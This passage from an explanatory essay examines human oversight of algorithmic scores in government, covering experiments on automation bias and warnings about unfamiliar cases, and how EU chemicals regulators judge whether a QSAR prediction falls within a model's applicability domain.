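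The right concerns automated decisions, so the ruling doesn't apply to every score that an official sees. But the same court held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't show that the right doesn't apply just by pointing out that an official made the final decision. European lawyers may have to distinguish between considering a score and relying on it, much as Roggensack did.

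### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green doubts that rules like Article 14 can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they expect people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging the quality of a model's advice and correcting its mistakes. Green thinks this makes such policies worse than useless, because a government can justify a faulty model by promising that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

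The bail study supports Green's view of most judges, and a warning about automation bias is unlikely to give them the oversight ability they lack. But one in ten judges improved on the algorithm, and Larimer County's child-protection teams got better results with a score than without one. People seem able to oversee some models under some conditions, so an agency needs to find out whether its own staff can.

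Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its duties are useful even if individual overseers are not. Providers have to measure a model's accuracy before they can state it, and agencies have to keep records to monitor a system. Auditors, journalists and courts may then find problems that a busy caseworker would miss. Wisconsin had used COMPAS statewide for more than four years when its supreme court noted that nobody had completed a validation study there. A rule requiring test results before use would have revealed the missing study much earlier.

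This reply is convincing about testing the model, but Green wants agencies to do more. Before adopting a model, they should have to show that it suits the task and that their proposed form of oversight works in practice, and then submit this evidence to public review. The AI Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether officials make better decisions with a system than without it. Virginia's experience suggests this is a serious omission. Its checklist was almost as accurate as a much more complex model, so it might well have passed a technical test. Only a study of judges' actual sentences could show that it had brought no detectable benefit.

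## Experiments that tell people about training data and unfamiliar cases

The EU's AI Act will require developers to describe a model's training data, where appropriate, to the agencies that use the model. Several experiments are relevant to whether this will help caseworkers who have to act on a score, though most used online volunteers and everyday tasks, such as pricing flats. General information about how a model works did little to help people judge its advice, and sometimes made them more likely to accept its mistakes. Warnings that a particular case was unusual helped more.

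Many of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used models much weaker than today's. The accuracy figures are outdated, but the way people responded to the models may still be informative.

### Videos about how a model was built

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Sometimes participants worked alone, and sometimes they saw a recommendation from a real image-recognition model. Some recommendations came with four short videos about the training data, the model's internal design, its accuracy on similar questions, and the numbers behind the recommendation. Participants had to watch all the videos for some questions and could skip them for others.

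The recommendations had a large effect, whether they were right or wrong.

| Share of correct answers | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Right recommendation | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong recommendation | 21.9% | 35.4% |

The videos did not help participants reject wrong recommendations. When participants had to watch them, they followed the crowd model 8 percentage points more often than when they saw only its recommendation. For animals the increase was 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

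People who watched the video about training data followed both right and wrong recommendations more often. The increase was statistically significant only for wrong recommendations that looked normal, meaning the picture was clear and the model wasn't obviously unsure. People who watched the video about the model's design showed the same pattern. These comparisons are weaker than the others because participants partly chose which videos to watch.

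Hearing that a model learned from a large collection of photographs doesn't help anyone work out whether it has mistaken a particular jaguar for a leopard, though people may find the information reassuring.

The participants were less gullible than the table suggests. They learned from the videos that the model's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% across different sets of questions, but the researchers had chosen the questions participants answered so that half the recommendations were wrong. Someone who gets 59% of the animals right alone should usually follow a model that they are told gets at least 72% right. With an ordinary mix of questions, following the model would have improved their results.

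Knowledge of machine learning offered some protection against wrong recommendations. The 19 participants who did best on a test of it, all of whom also had strong maths, resisted them better than most other groups. Maths seemed to matter too, since among people with moderate knowledge of machine learning who had to watch the videos, those with stronger maths and logic coped better. More of the low scorers than of either higher-scoring group called themselves experts, so an agency shouldn't choose who oversees a model just by asking who understands AI.

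Other research on explaining a model's data or pipeline has measured what people think of the model, not how well they use its advice. In *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), Anik and Bunt found that describing training data to users could affect how much they trusted a system and help them assess its fairness. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues explained the pipeline of a job-seeker model to 30 people. Austria's employment service had planned to use this model but never put it into regular operation. Participants followed a fictional job seeker from her personal data to her chance of employment, which the model rated as "medium" and an employee then confirmed.

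Afterwards, participants could discuss, in varying depth, whether the model was fair. That ability could help an official who has to defend a model or object to it, but it doesn't show that the official would notice if the model had put Hannah in the wrong group.

### Visible formulas and unusual flats

Seeing how a model calculates its predictions can make mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Everyone saw the same predictions from a linear regression, but only some people saw the formula, with the amount it added for each bathroom or square foot. The formula used either two or eight features of the flat.

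In the first experiment, 1,250 participants priced ten ordinary flats and then two that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. About a fifth of them worked without a model, for comparison. The model was linear, so it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and it priced these two flats much too high. Participants who saw the model's formula had the information to work out why, but they corrected the mistake less than those who didn't see it.

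Seeing a formula with only two features helped people predict the model's output. But it didn't make them follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary flats, where following it would have helped because their own estimates were worse than the model's.

The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from noticing how odd the flat was. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw extra text pointing out that a flat had a peculiar layout. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

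The results give some support to Douglas County's practice of showing child-protection teams the score only after a preliminary decision. A team that has already discussed the case may be more likely to notice what is unusual about it. But pricing flats is very different from screening reports of abuse, and Larimer's teams did well seeing the score early on.

### People don't reliably notice unfamiliar cases

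The flats were visibly odd, but a case can look ordinary to an official and still differ from everything in the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) created this situation in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They trained one model to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, using only people aged 25 or over, and then tested it on younger people as well. They did the same for reoffending within two years, with a cutoff of 26. They also trained a third model to identify people's professions from longer online biographies, then tested it on short ones.

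For each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some worked without help, while others saw the model's prediction with the most important features highlighted. Participants could see a defendant's age, but nothing on the screen showed that the model's training data included no one that young.

| Task | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: model alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: model alone |
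|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap shrank or disappeared, but people never did significantly better than the model, partly because young defendants were harder for people to judge too. In the two crime tasks, neither the people nor the models did much better than guessing, which would get 50% right. Unfamiliar cases may reduce the models' accuracy less in practice, because the researchers chose the age and length limits to make it fall as much as possible.

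In the crime tasks, people agreed with the model less often about young defendants and less often when its predictions were wrong, as one would hope. In the profession task, however, they agreed with it more on unfamiliar biographies. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin also found that people relied on a model more when cases differed from its training data. So people can't be counted on to become more careful when a case is new to the model, at least if nobody tells them it is.

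Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see whether the prediction changed, much as the Swedish employment agency could let its caseworkers do. People in the crime tasks were more likely to find this feature useful, but it didn't make them more accurate. They were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. This is a reason to test such a feature before giving it to caseworkers.

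### How much a warning can help

As an invented example, suppose a model is right in 90% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones, while an official working alone is right in 70% of both. The official would do best to follow the model in familiar cases and use their own judgement in the rest, but they need some way to tell which cases are familiar.

| What the official does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
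|---|---|
| Uses their own judgement every time | 700 |
| Follows the model every time | 830 |
| Uses their own judgement in 200 cases picked at random | 804 |
| Uses their own judgement when a perfect warning appears | 860 |
| Uses their own judgement when an imperfect warning appears | 838 |

A perfect warning appears in all 200 unfamiliar cases and no others. The official gets 140 of these cases right, 30 more than the model's 110.

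The imperfect warning appears in 160 of the unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, in 80 of the 800 familiar ones. Each correct warning adds an average of 0.15 correct decisions, because the official is right 70% of the time and the model 55%. Each false alarm loses an average of 0.20, because the official is still right 70% of the time but the model would have been right 90% of the time. The net gain is 160 × 0.15 − 80 × 0.20 = 8 correct decisions, about a quarter of the gain from a perfect warning.

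With 120 false alarms, the gain would disappear. Imperfect warnings are also less useful when unfamiliar cases are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases were unfamiliar, a warning with the same error rates would appear in 40 of them and in 95 familiar ones. An official who always acted on the warning would make 13 fewer correct decisions than one who always followed the model.

Telling staff a general fact about the training data can backfire, and the random overrides in the table show why. Suppose an agency truthfully tells its staff that the model is less reliable on cases unlike its training data. If they can't tell which cases those are, they may override it more often. They then lose more correct decisions in familiar cases than they gain in unfamiliar ones. The five cautions that Wisconsin requires have the same weakness, since they don't vary by defendant.

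Some general facts about a model let officials work out which cases to doubt. If a judge knows that the training data contained nobody under 25, they can check the date of birth in the file. Knowing that the model learned from 1.1 million profiles doesn't help a caseworker in this way, because they can't compare that number with anything in an individual case.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes telling people how a model performs on particular subgroups. The benefits model in the earlier example was right for 95% of employees but only 60% of the self-employed. Those two numbers would be more useful to a caseworker than a long account of how the agency collected the data.

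Even a warning that perfectly identifies unfamiliar cases helps only if the official judges those cases better than the model does. The 70% in the example is generous compared with the results of Liu and colleagues' experiment. If participants had used their own judgement in every unfamiliar case, they would have gained about 1 correct decision per 100 on release terms, but lost nearly 2 on reoffending and 8 on professions. The profession model was less accurate on short biographies than on long ones, but still more accurate than the participants. A warning that a case is unfamiliar should therefore prompt an official to look for more information rather than automatically reject the model's advice.

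### Experiments with warnings about single cases

The best evidence for such warnings comes from *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues. Online participants could adjust a model's predictions, and ideally would have adjusted them more in cases unlike the training data. But people who saw a mixture of typical and unusual cases adjusted the two kinds too similarly. On average, their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind of case. This suggests that people can learn how much to adjust, but have trouble telling which cases need it when they face a mixture, as officials usually do.

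The researchers then added a warning when a case had values outside the usual range, which reduced the average deviation by 35%. A message confirming that a case was typical reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. The messages also helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data, as real cases often are.

These effects are large and fit the result with the flats, where a note about the odd layouts also helped. But the deviation is the distance from the best possible prediction, so a 49% reduction doesn't mean 49% fewer wrong decisions. The messages also seem to have been accurate, whereas an agency's warnings would include false alarms and miss some cases.

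A model's confidence score doesn't always warn users that a case is unfamiliar. A model trained only on cats and dogs has to call a squirrel one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. Some newer models can detect that a picture belongs to neither group. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, a 2025 study by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, tested how people respond to such a model.

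In one experiment, 130 participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures at a time. The model made five mistakes in each set, and a yellow border marked all five as low-confidence. Half the participants saw mistakes in which the model had mixed up cats and dogs, while the others saw it mislabel squirrels and other small animals that it had never learned to classify. The second group responded faster and felt they understood the model better, but corrected fewer of its mistakes.

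Every group in the experiment saw yellow borders, so it can't show whether the warnings helped overall. It does show that people can feel they understand a model's limits without getting better at correcting its errors. Officials who say a novelty warning is clear may still not use it well, so an agency would need to check their decisions.

People seem to take such warnings seriously. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports an online study of health apps in which participants saw a confidence score based on how far the data had shifted from the model's training data. They trusted low-scoring results less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. An agency that shows such warnings must also decide what a caseworker should do after distrusting a result, since the claimant still needs an answer.

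Another option is to show how the model did on similar past cases. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), people estimated prices with the help of a model and saw comparable items alongside its predictions. One participant noticed that the model had priced all the comparable items too low, so they raised its estimate. Another found the comparable items hard to use because the model had priced some too high and others too low. These individual remarks don't show that the method improves accuracy. But similar past cases could give an official both a reason to doubt an estimate and a direction in which to adjust it, which a bare warning doesn't.

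### Two good models that disagree

Even when a case closely resembles the training data, its score can depend on choices that developers could reasonably have made differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices affected decisions at a selective American university. Admissions officers there saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission.

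The researchers built two models with the same method and inputs, training one on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. Either choice was defensible, because more data usually helps but older data may be out of date. The models were almost equally accurate. They scored 0.87 and 0.88 in one test, and 0.81 and 0.82 in another, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Yet the two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For about one in five, the scores were at least three points apart, so one model might give someone a 7 and the other a 4. They disagreed most in the middle of the scale and least at the extremes. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Because of it, a caseworker shouldn't read much into the difference between a 5 and a 6, even if the model has an excellent record overall.

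For each applicant, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown had a 4.4% chance of admission, compared with 4.0% for those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it didn't grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions, which is right in absolute terms: the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. But few of these applicants got in, so an extra 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter. The experiment rules out officers following the score mechanically, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

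The experiment also can't show whether the officers noticed anything wrong with the scores, because the researchers didn't measure this. Officers saw one score per application and didn't know which model had produced it, so they couldn't see that another model disagreed. The result would be the same if they gave the scores little weight or if they took them seriously but ignored small differences.

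If the admissions officers mostly ignored the scores, the model's arbitrary choices did little harm, but the model probably did little good either. The admissions office had introduced the scores to help officers decide where to focus, but the experiment had no group without scores, so it couldn't show whether they helped. It also had no correct answers for comparison, because the models predicted the university's own past decisions.

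An agency could reveal these disagreements by running both models and showing officials the two scores. An official who sees "4 or 7" learns that the score is uncertain for this particular person, which an overall accuracy figure can't show. Nobody in the admissions experiment saw both scores, so the experiment didn't test whether this would help. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if neither was trained on data about anyone like the applicant.

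### From online volunteers to officials

Warnings about unfamiliar cases could be more or less useful to officials than to online volunteers. A caseworker can ring the claimant, ask for a document or consult a colleague, while a volunteer who learns that a flat is unusual has only the numbers on the screen. Caseworkers' accuracy in unfamiliar cases might therefore rise well above what they could manage from the file alone. But warnings may help them less if they have a queue of other cases, a manager who tracks overrides, and dozens of warnings a day.

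Professional experience might make officials less likely to accept wrong advice. Allegheny's hotline staff acted on 57% of mistaken high-risk flags, whereas the volunteers identifying animals followed 78% of wrong recommendations. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the hotline staff also had other information. The admissions officers were experienced too, but the university presented the score to them as a rough guide to where to look rather than as a recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much of their independence came from expertise and how much from this presentation.

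The design of an experiment can change how people respond to a model. Raji (2025) argues that researchers usually rely on simplified assumptions about this, and that their choices can bias the measured effect. In the experiments with animals and defendants, half the recommendations were wrong or half the cases were unfamiliar. Volunteers who keep seeing unfamiliar cases may stay alert to them, while an official who sees one a month may have stopped looking and might need the warning more. However, when unfamiliar cases are rare, a higher proportion of warnings are false alarms.

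Officials also rarely find out whether a model was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. Officials probably feel confident mostly about routine cases. If so, they could come to trust a model because it agrees with them on those cases, and then continue to trust it on unfamiliar ones, where that trust is less warranted.

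Training might help, but perhaps not everyone. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined lessons about machine learning, while *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that helped people judge their own ability. After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves relied on the model more appropriately, but reliance could get worse among people who had underrated themselves. An agency that gives all its staff the same warning against trusting their own judgement might improve some people's decisions and worsen others'.

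Results may not carry over from one topic to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out the best way to combine human and AI predictions on some topics, then applies the same formula to a new one. On a set of forecasting questions, the formula lost accuracy on some topics but not others, and it did better than expected on questions about prices. The researchers found these differences hard to anticipate. A benefits office that has learned when to trust its staff over a model on housing claims would have to test this again for disability claims.

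## How chemicals regulators check whether a model applies

In the experiments with volunteers, a warning that one case was unusual helped more than general information about a model. Chemicals regulators require a similar check. In the European Union, a company that wants to submit a model's prediction instead of a laboratory test must show that the chemical falls within the model's applicability domain, the range of cases in which its predictions count as reliable. An official then decides whether to accept the prediction.

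### Predicting what a chemical does from its structure

A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure, such as whether it damages DNA or how much of it builds up in fish. Some QSARs are rule-based systems that search a molecule for fragments known to be harmful, which toxicologists call alerts. Others are learned from chemicals that laboratories have already tested. The learned models rely on the assumption that chemicals with similar structures usually behave similarly.

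Regulators want such models because most chemicals that people are exposed to lack measured values for important properties, and tests are slow and expensive. *OPERA models for predicting physicochemical properties and environmental fate endpoints* (Mansouri, Grulke and colleagues, 2018) describes a free set of QSARs from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which the agency used to make predictions for about 750,000 chemicals. The European Commission also wants to reduce the use of animals in testing. Its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) counts more than 15 million animals used in regulatory tests between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety.

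An official who accepts a bad prediction may miss a hazard, while one who rejects a good prediction may cause a needless animal test. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. Even so, in *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reported that data from animal tests on long-term effects had increased, mainly because it had asked for new tests where companies' alternatives did not comply with the rules.

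QSARs still fill only a small share of the gaps. They made up 2.7% of the information companies supplied, according to CIRS's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives*, a consultancy's summary of figures up to July 2025. Read-across, in which a company uses the measured result for a similar chemical, made up 24.4%.

REACHOnline's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* reproduces the four conditions REACH sets for using a QSAR result instead of a test. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within its applicability domain, the result must be adequate for the purpose, and the company must document the method properly.

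### Judging the model, then the prediction

The conditions resemble principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 2004. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists five things regulators should know about a model.

| Principle | What it means |
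|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | Which property the model predicts, and which kind of experiment measured it |
| An unambiguous algorithm | A description clear enough for someone else to reproduce the predictions |
| A defined domain of applicability | The structures, properties and mechanisms for which the model can predict reliably |
| Measures of fit, robustness and predictivity | How well the model fits its training data and predicts other chemicals |
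| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | A chemical or biological reason for the link between structure and property |

Other fields call the endpoint the target. The principles include the domain because a model simplifies chemistry and can't handle every type of chemical.

In practice, regulators found that a model could satisfy all five principles and still give an unacceptable prediction for a particular chemical. More than 40 experts therefore helped to write a second set of checks, the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). It has one checklist for the model, which an official can reuse, and another for each prediction. The second covers four principles:

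1. The input must be correct.
2. The substance should be within the applicability domain.
3. The prediction should be reliable.
4. The outcome should be fit for the regulatory purpose.

The checklist divides these into 14 elements. The official rates the uncertainty of each as low, medium or high, then gives an overall rating that puts more weight on the critical elements. A prediction with low or medium uncertainty is normally acceptable, though each authority can set its own standard. The second edition, the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), adds a standard form for results that combine several predictions.

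The fourth principle can rule out an accurate prediction. Suppose a regulation treats chemicals differently above and below a water solubility of 0.10 mg per litre. If a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the official can't tell which side of the limit the chemical is on. A model may also predict the wrong property. For example, a model trained on how fast a chemical starts to break down can't establish how long it takes to break down completely.

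ECHA does not plan to publish its assessments of models, partly because in the past companies sometimes wrongly assumed that if a model was acceptable, all its predictions were too. The agency explained this after a March 2024 webinar, in its *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation*.

### Measuring similarity to training data

Chemists have several ways to check whether a new chemical resembles the training data, and a small invented model shows how they differ. The model uses a single input, log P, to predict how much of a chemical builds up in fish. Log P describes how much more readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water, and each extra point means a tenfold increase in that ratio. The model's training data consist of 20 chemicals, ten with a log P of 2 and ten with a log P of 4.

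The simplest check is whether the new chemical's inputs lie within the range of the training data, here a log P of 2 to 4. But as *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) notes, a range check can overlook gaps in the data. A chemical with a log P of 3 passes even if the training data contains no similar chemical.

Leverage measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data, relative to how spread out those data are. With one input, the formula is

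h = 1/n + (x − mean)²/S

where n is the number of training chemicals, x is the new chemical's value, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the training values from their mean. Here n is 20 and the mean is 3. Each training chemical is 1 away from the mean, so S is also 20.

A chemical with a log P of 4 has a leverage of h = 1/20 + 1²/20 = 0.10, and one with a log P of 7 has h = 1/20 + 4²/20 = 0.85. A common limit is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals. That average is the number of fitted values (two, a starting value and a weight) divided by n, so the limit is 3 × 2/20 = 0.30, which corresponds to log P values of about 0.8 and 5.2. The first chemical is within the limit and the second is well outside it.

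With several inputs, the software does the same calculation with matrices. The leverages of the training chemicals are the diagonal entries of H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is a table with one row per training chemical and one column per input. The calculation can detect an unusual combination of inputs even when each input is within its range.

A third approach is to measure the distance to the nearest training chemicals. The table compares the three methods for four new chemicals.

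| Log P | Range check (2 to 4) | Leverage (limit 0.30) | Distance to nearest training chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Inside | 0.05, inside | 1 |
| 4 | Inside | 0.10, inside | 0 |
| 4.5 | Outside | 0.16, inside | 0.5 |
| 7 | Outside | 0.85, outside | 3 |

The chemical at 3 has the lowest possible leverage because it is at the centre of the data's range, but there are no data points near it. The chemical at 4.5 is out of range but closer to actual data points. An official who sees only "inside the domain" can't tell which case applies.

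Chemists also compare structures directly. Software converts each molecule into a "fingerprint", a list of the small structural features it contains. Tanimoto similarity is the number of features two chemicals share, divided by the number found in either. If one has 8 features, the other has 10, and they share 6, then 12 features appear in at least one of them and the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5. A value of 1 means the fingerprints are identical. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) uses a distance based on this ratio, but cautions that the distance gives relative uncertainty, not the size of the error. A similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean a prediction is half as accurate or has a 50% chance of being right.

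The EPA's OPERA combines leverage with a local index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the chemical is to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. Mansouri and colleagues explain how to interpret the two together.

| Leverage | Local index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Above 0.6 | Reliable |
| Inside | 0.4 to 0.6 | In a gap in the training data, so use with caution |
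| Outside | Above 0.6 | Can be trusted, because it has close neighbours |
| Outside | 0.4 to 0.6 | On the edge of the data, with average reliability |
| Outside | Below 0.4 | May be unreliable |

For example, the flame retardant BDE-150 falls outside the model's domain when measured by leverage, but its local index is 0.62, so its prediction is usable. A rule that excluded every chemical outside the domain would have rejected that prediction.

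### What an assessor reads beside a prediction

An OPERA report shows up to five of the closest training chemicals, with the measured and predicted value for each. It also gives a confidence level based on how accurately the model predicts the values for those chemicals. To keep the test fair, the software predicts each chemical's value without using that chemical's own measurement.

This record can matter more than similarity. Suppose a regulator is concerned about chemicals with a bioconcentration factor above 2,000 litres per kilogram, meaning that they build up strongly in fish. A model predicts 900 for two new chemicals, each equally similar to its neighbours. (The predictions and measurements are invented.)

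| | Neighbours' measured values | Model's predictions for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | 700, 850, 1,000 | 750, 800, 1,100 |
| Chemical B | 600, 2,600, 3,100 | 800, 1,000, 1,200 |

The prediction for A looks sound. For B, the model's estimates for two of the three neighbours were far too low, which put them on the wrong side of the limit. An official therefore has reason to doubt the predicted 900 and to suspect that the true value is higher. Neither the model's overall accuracy nor a warning that B was unusual would have given the official grounds for both the doubt and the suspicion.

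This evidence is especially relevant because OPERA predicts a property by averaging the values of the three to seven nearest neighbours, with more weight on the closest. So the chemicals listed in the report are much the same ones that produced the prediction. The Swedish caseworkers' lists of factors were much more loosely linked to the recommendation.

ECHA's experts give more weight to these neighbours, which they call analogues, than to any formula, and they don't use the Tanimoto number. They check whether the analogues make sense for the property in question and whether the model predicts them well. ECHA usually refuses predictions from a Danish database that labels each chemical as inside or outside the domain without giving reasons, because the experts can't check the label. It accepts the related Danish QSAR Models, which supply more detail.

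ECHA won't reject a prediction just because the chemical is slightly outside the model's domain on one input, provided the chemical has good analogues that the model predicts accurately. This is sensible, although REACH appears to require that the substance fall within the domain. If the prediction has other problems, ECHA may cite the breach as a further objection. The OECD is stricter about chemicals that are clearly outside the domain. Officials should normally disregard those predictions, but new measurements on similar chemicals can still justify trusting the model.

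Officials can accept an opaque model under this system. ECHA has accepted some results from models based on artificial intelligence, and it assesses them as it does older QSARs. Its staff want clear documentation, a way to trace how the prediction was made, and evidence on close analogues. They don't always need the full algorithm if they can run the software and get the same result. The agency told companies not to submit ChatGPT's answers about whether a substance is toxic, because those answers may be fabricated and may change from one day to the next.

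Wisconsin's judges could neither rerun COMPAS nor see its record on people similar to the defendant.

ECHA has a particular reason to rerun predictions because the company submitting them usually wants its chemical approved, so staff need to know that the model really produced the reported result. The system also depends on paperwork that companies don't always provide. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which runs a similar scheme, expects one report on the model and another on the prediction. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* says that some companies had not properly documented their QSAR estimates of vapour pressure.

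### How much errors grow with distance

Models tend to be less accurate on less familiar chemicals. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a model to predict the results of 11 kinds of toxicity test. They put each cluster of similar chemicals entirely in either the training data or the test data, which makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognizing close relatives. The model scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS's general scale in California on the same measure. It separated toxic from non-toxic chemicals better, and gave more accurate probabilities, when the chemicals were more similar to its training data.

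*ToxLens* can also return both "toxic" and "non-toxic" when the evidence isn't strong enough to choose between them. This method, conformal prediction, can guarantee a chosen error rate on average, but only if new chemicals come from the same mix as those used to calibrate it. That assumption is least likely to hold for unfamiliar chemicals. Strømme and colleagues also used their calibration chemicals to select the model, so they treat their 5% error rate as a target rather than a guarantee.

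*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) also found that typical errors generally grew with distance from the training data. It grouped cases by this distance, which in 16 of 20 tests perfectly separated the groups with acceptable errors from those with larger ones. But these were group averages, and an official has to decide about one chemical. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) stresses that a single case close to the training data can have a larger error than one further away.

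A model with a good overall record can still fail on particular groups of chemicals. Mansouri and colleagues picked out 280 chemicals for which an older model, KOWWIN, predicted log P much too high. Its typical error on them was 2.79 points, or a factor of about 600, compared with 1.19 points (a factor of about 15) for OPERA. The comparison is unfair to KOWWIN, because the chemicals were chosen for its failures on them. But such a group can easily go unnoticed, since 280 chemicals barely affect the average for about 10,000. The chemicals also shared no obvious structural feature that a user could have taken as a warning.

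OPERA also predicted poorly for some groups of chemicals. An earlier version underestimated log P for all nine flame retardants that laboratories later measured in one group. The errors ranged from 0.6 to 2.2 log units, or up to about 150-fold. The developers added the measurements to the training data, and the new predictions fit them closely, as expected for chemicals used in training. The developers hope that predictions for the 200 related flame retardants have also improved, but the nine measurements can't confirm this.

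### When similarity misleads

The limit for "similar enough" is partly arbitrary. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a study of new scents, derived a minimum Tanimoto similarity of about 0.25 from its training data, then used 0.35 to select candidates because it was a round number between that and 0.40. The paper reports results for all three limits because the choice strongly affected which molecules qualified. A molecule whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.30 qualifies at 0.25 but not at 0.35 or 0.40.

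Developers also have some control over how accurate their model looks, because they define its domain and a narrower domain generally gives better accuracy figures. ECHA told companies that regulators and developers have never agreed on the best definition, so it uses the developer's definition and assesses the reliability of the prediction separately.

Chemicals with similar structures can still behave very differently. The solvents hexane and heptane are both simple chains of carbon and hydrogen, and heptane is one carbon longer. Hexane can cause lasting nerve damage because the body converts it into a compound that is toxic to nerves, while heptane is much less harmful to them. The OECD therefore asks officials to consider what a chemical turns into, and warns that similarity scores alone may not be enough. A fragment of a molecule can be crucial for one property and irrelevant to another,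 and some chemicals are dangerous only because two reactive fragments occur together.

If a rule-based system finds no harmful fragment in a molecule, the molecule may be safe, or it may contain a harmful fragment that isn't on the system's list. ECHA doesn't accept the absence of an alert as evidence of safety without further information. A low child-protection score is similarly ambiguous, because the agency may have few records about the family.

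As a safeguard, international guidelines on DNA-damaging impurities in medicines require two models that work in different ways, one rule-based and one statistical. Agreement between them is stronger evidence if they have different training data and inputs. Britain's Committee on Mutagenicity, which advises the government, describes a further check in its *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*. Experts generally weigh QSAR results together with experimental data.

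This research measures models' errors and gives good reasons to check similarity and local performance, but it doesn't show how many bad predictions ECHA's staff catch or how many good ones they reject. Experts who choose analogues by judgement could also favour those that support what they already believe.

### What is missing when the cases are people

A welfare office could calculate leverage or nearest neighbours for its claimants as easily as a chemist does for molecules. The results would be harder to trust, because two claimants with identical records can still differ in ways that nobody wrote down. Chemists have less of this problem because a molecule's structure describes it almost completely, so two samples of pure hexane, for example, have the same toxicity.

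The link between inputs and outcome is also more stable in chemistry. Hexane is as toxic now as it was in 1995, so a measurement from then can still be useful. Fraud changes as people learn to avoid detection, and a fraud model's closest past cases may come from before a change in the benefit rules. Weather forecasting is in between, since physical laws stay the same but extreme storms can exceed anything in the records.

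The neighbours are useful to a chemicals regulator because laboratories measured their properties in experiments that others can repeat. In child protection, the recorded outcome is removal from home, which the agency helps to decide. A model that reproduces the agency's past mistakes could therefore have an excellent record on the five most similar children.

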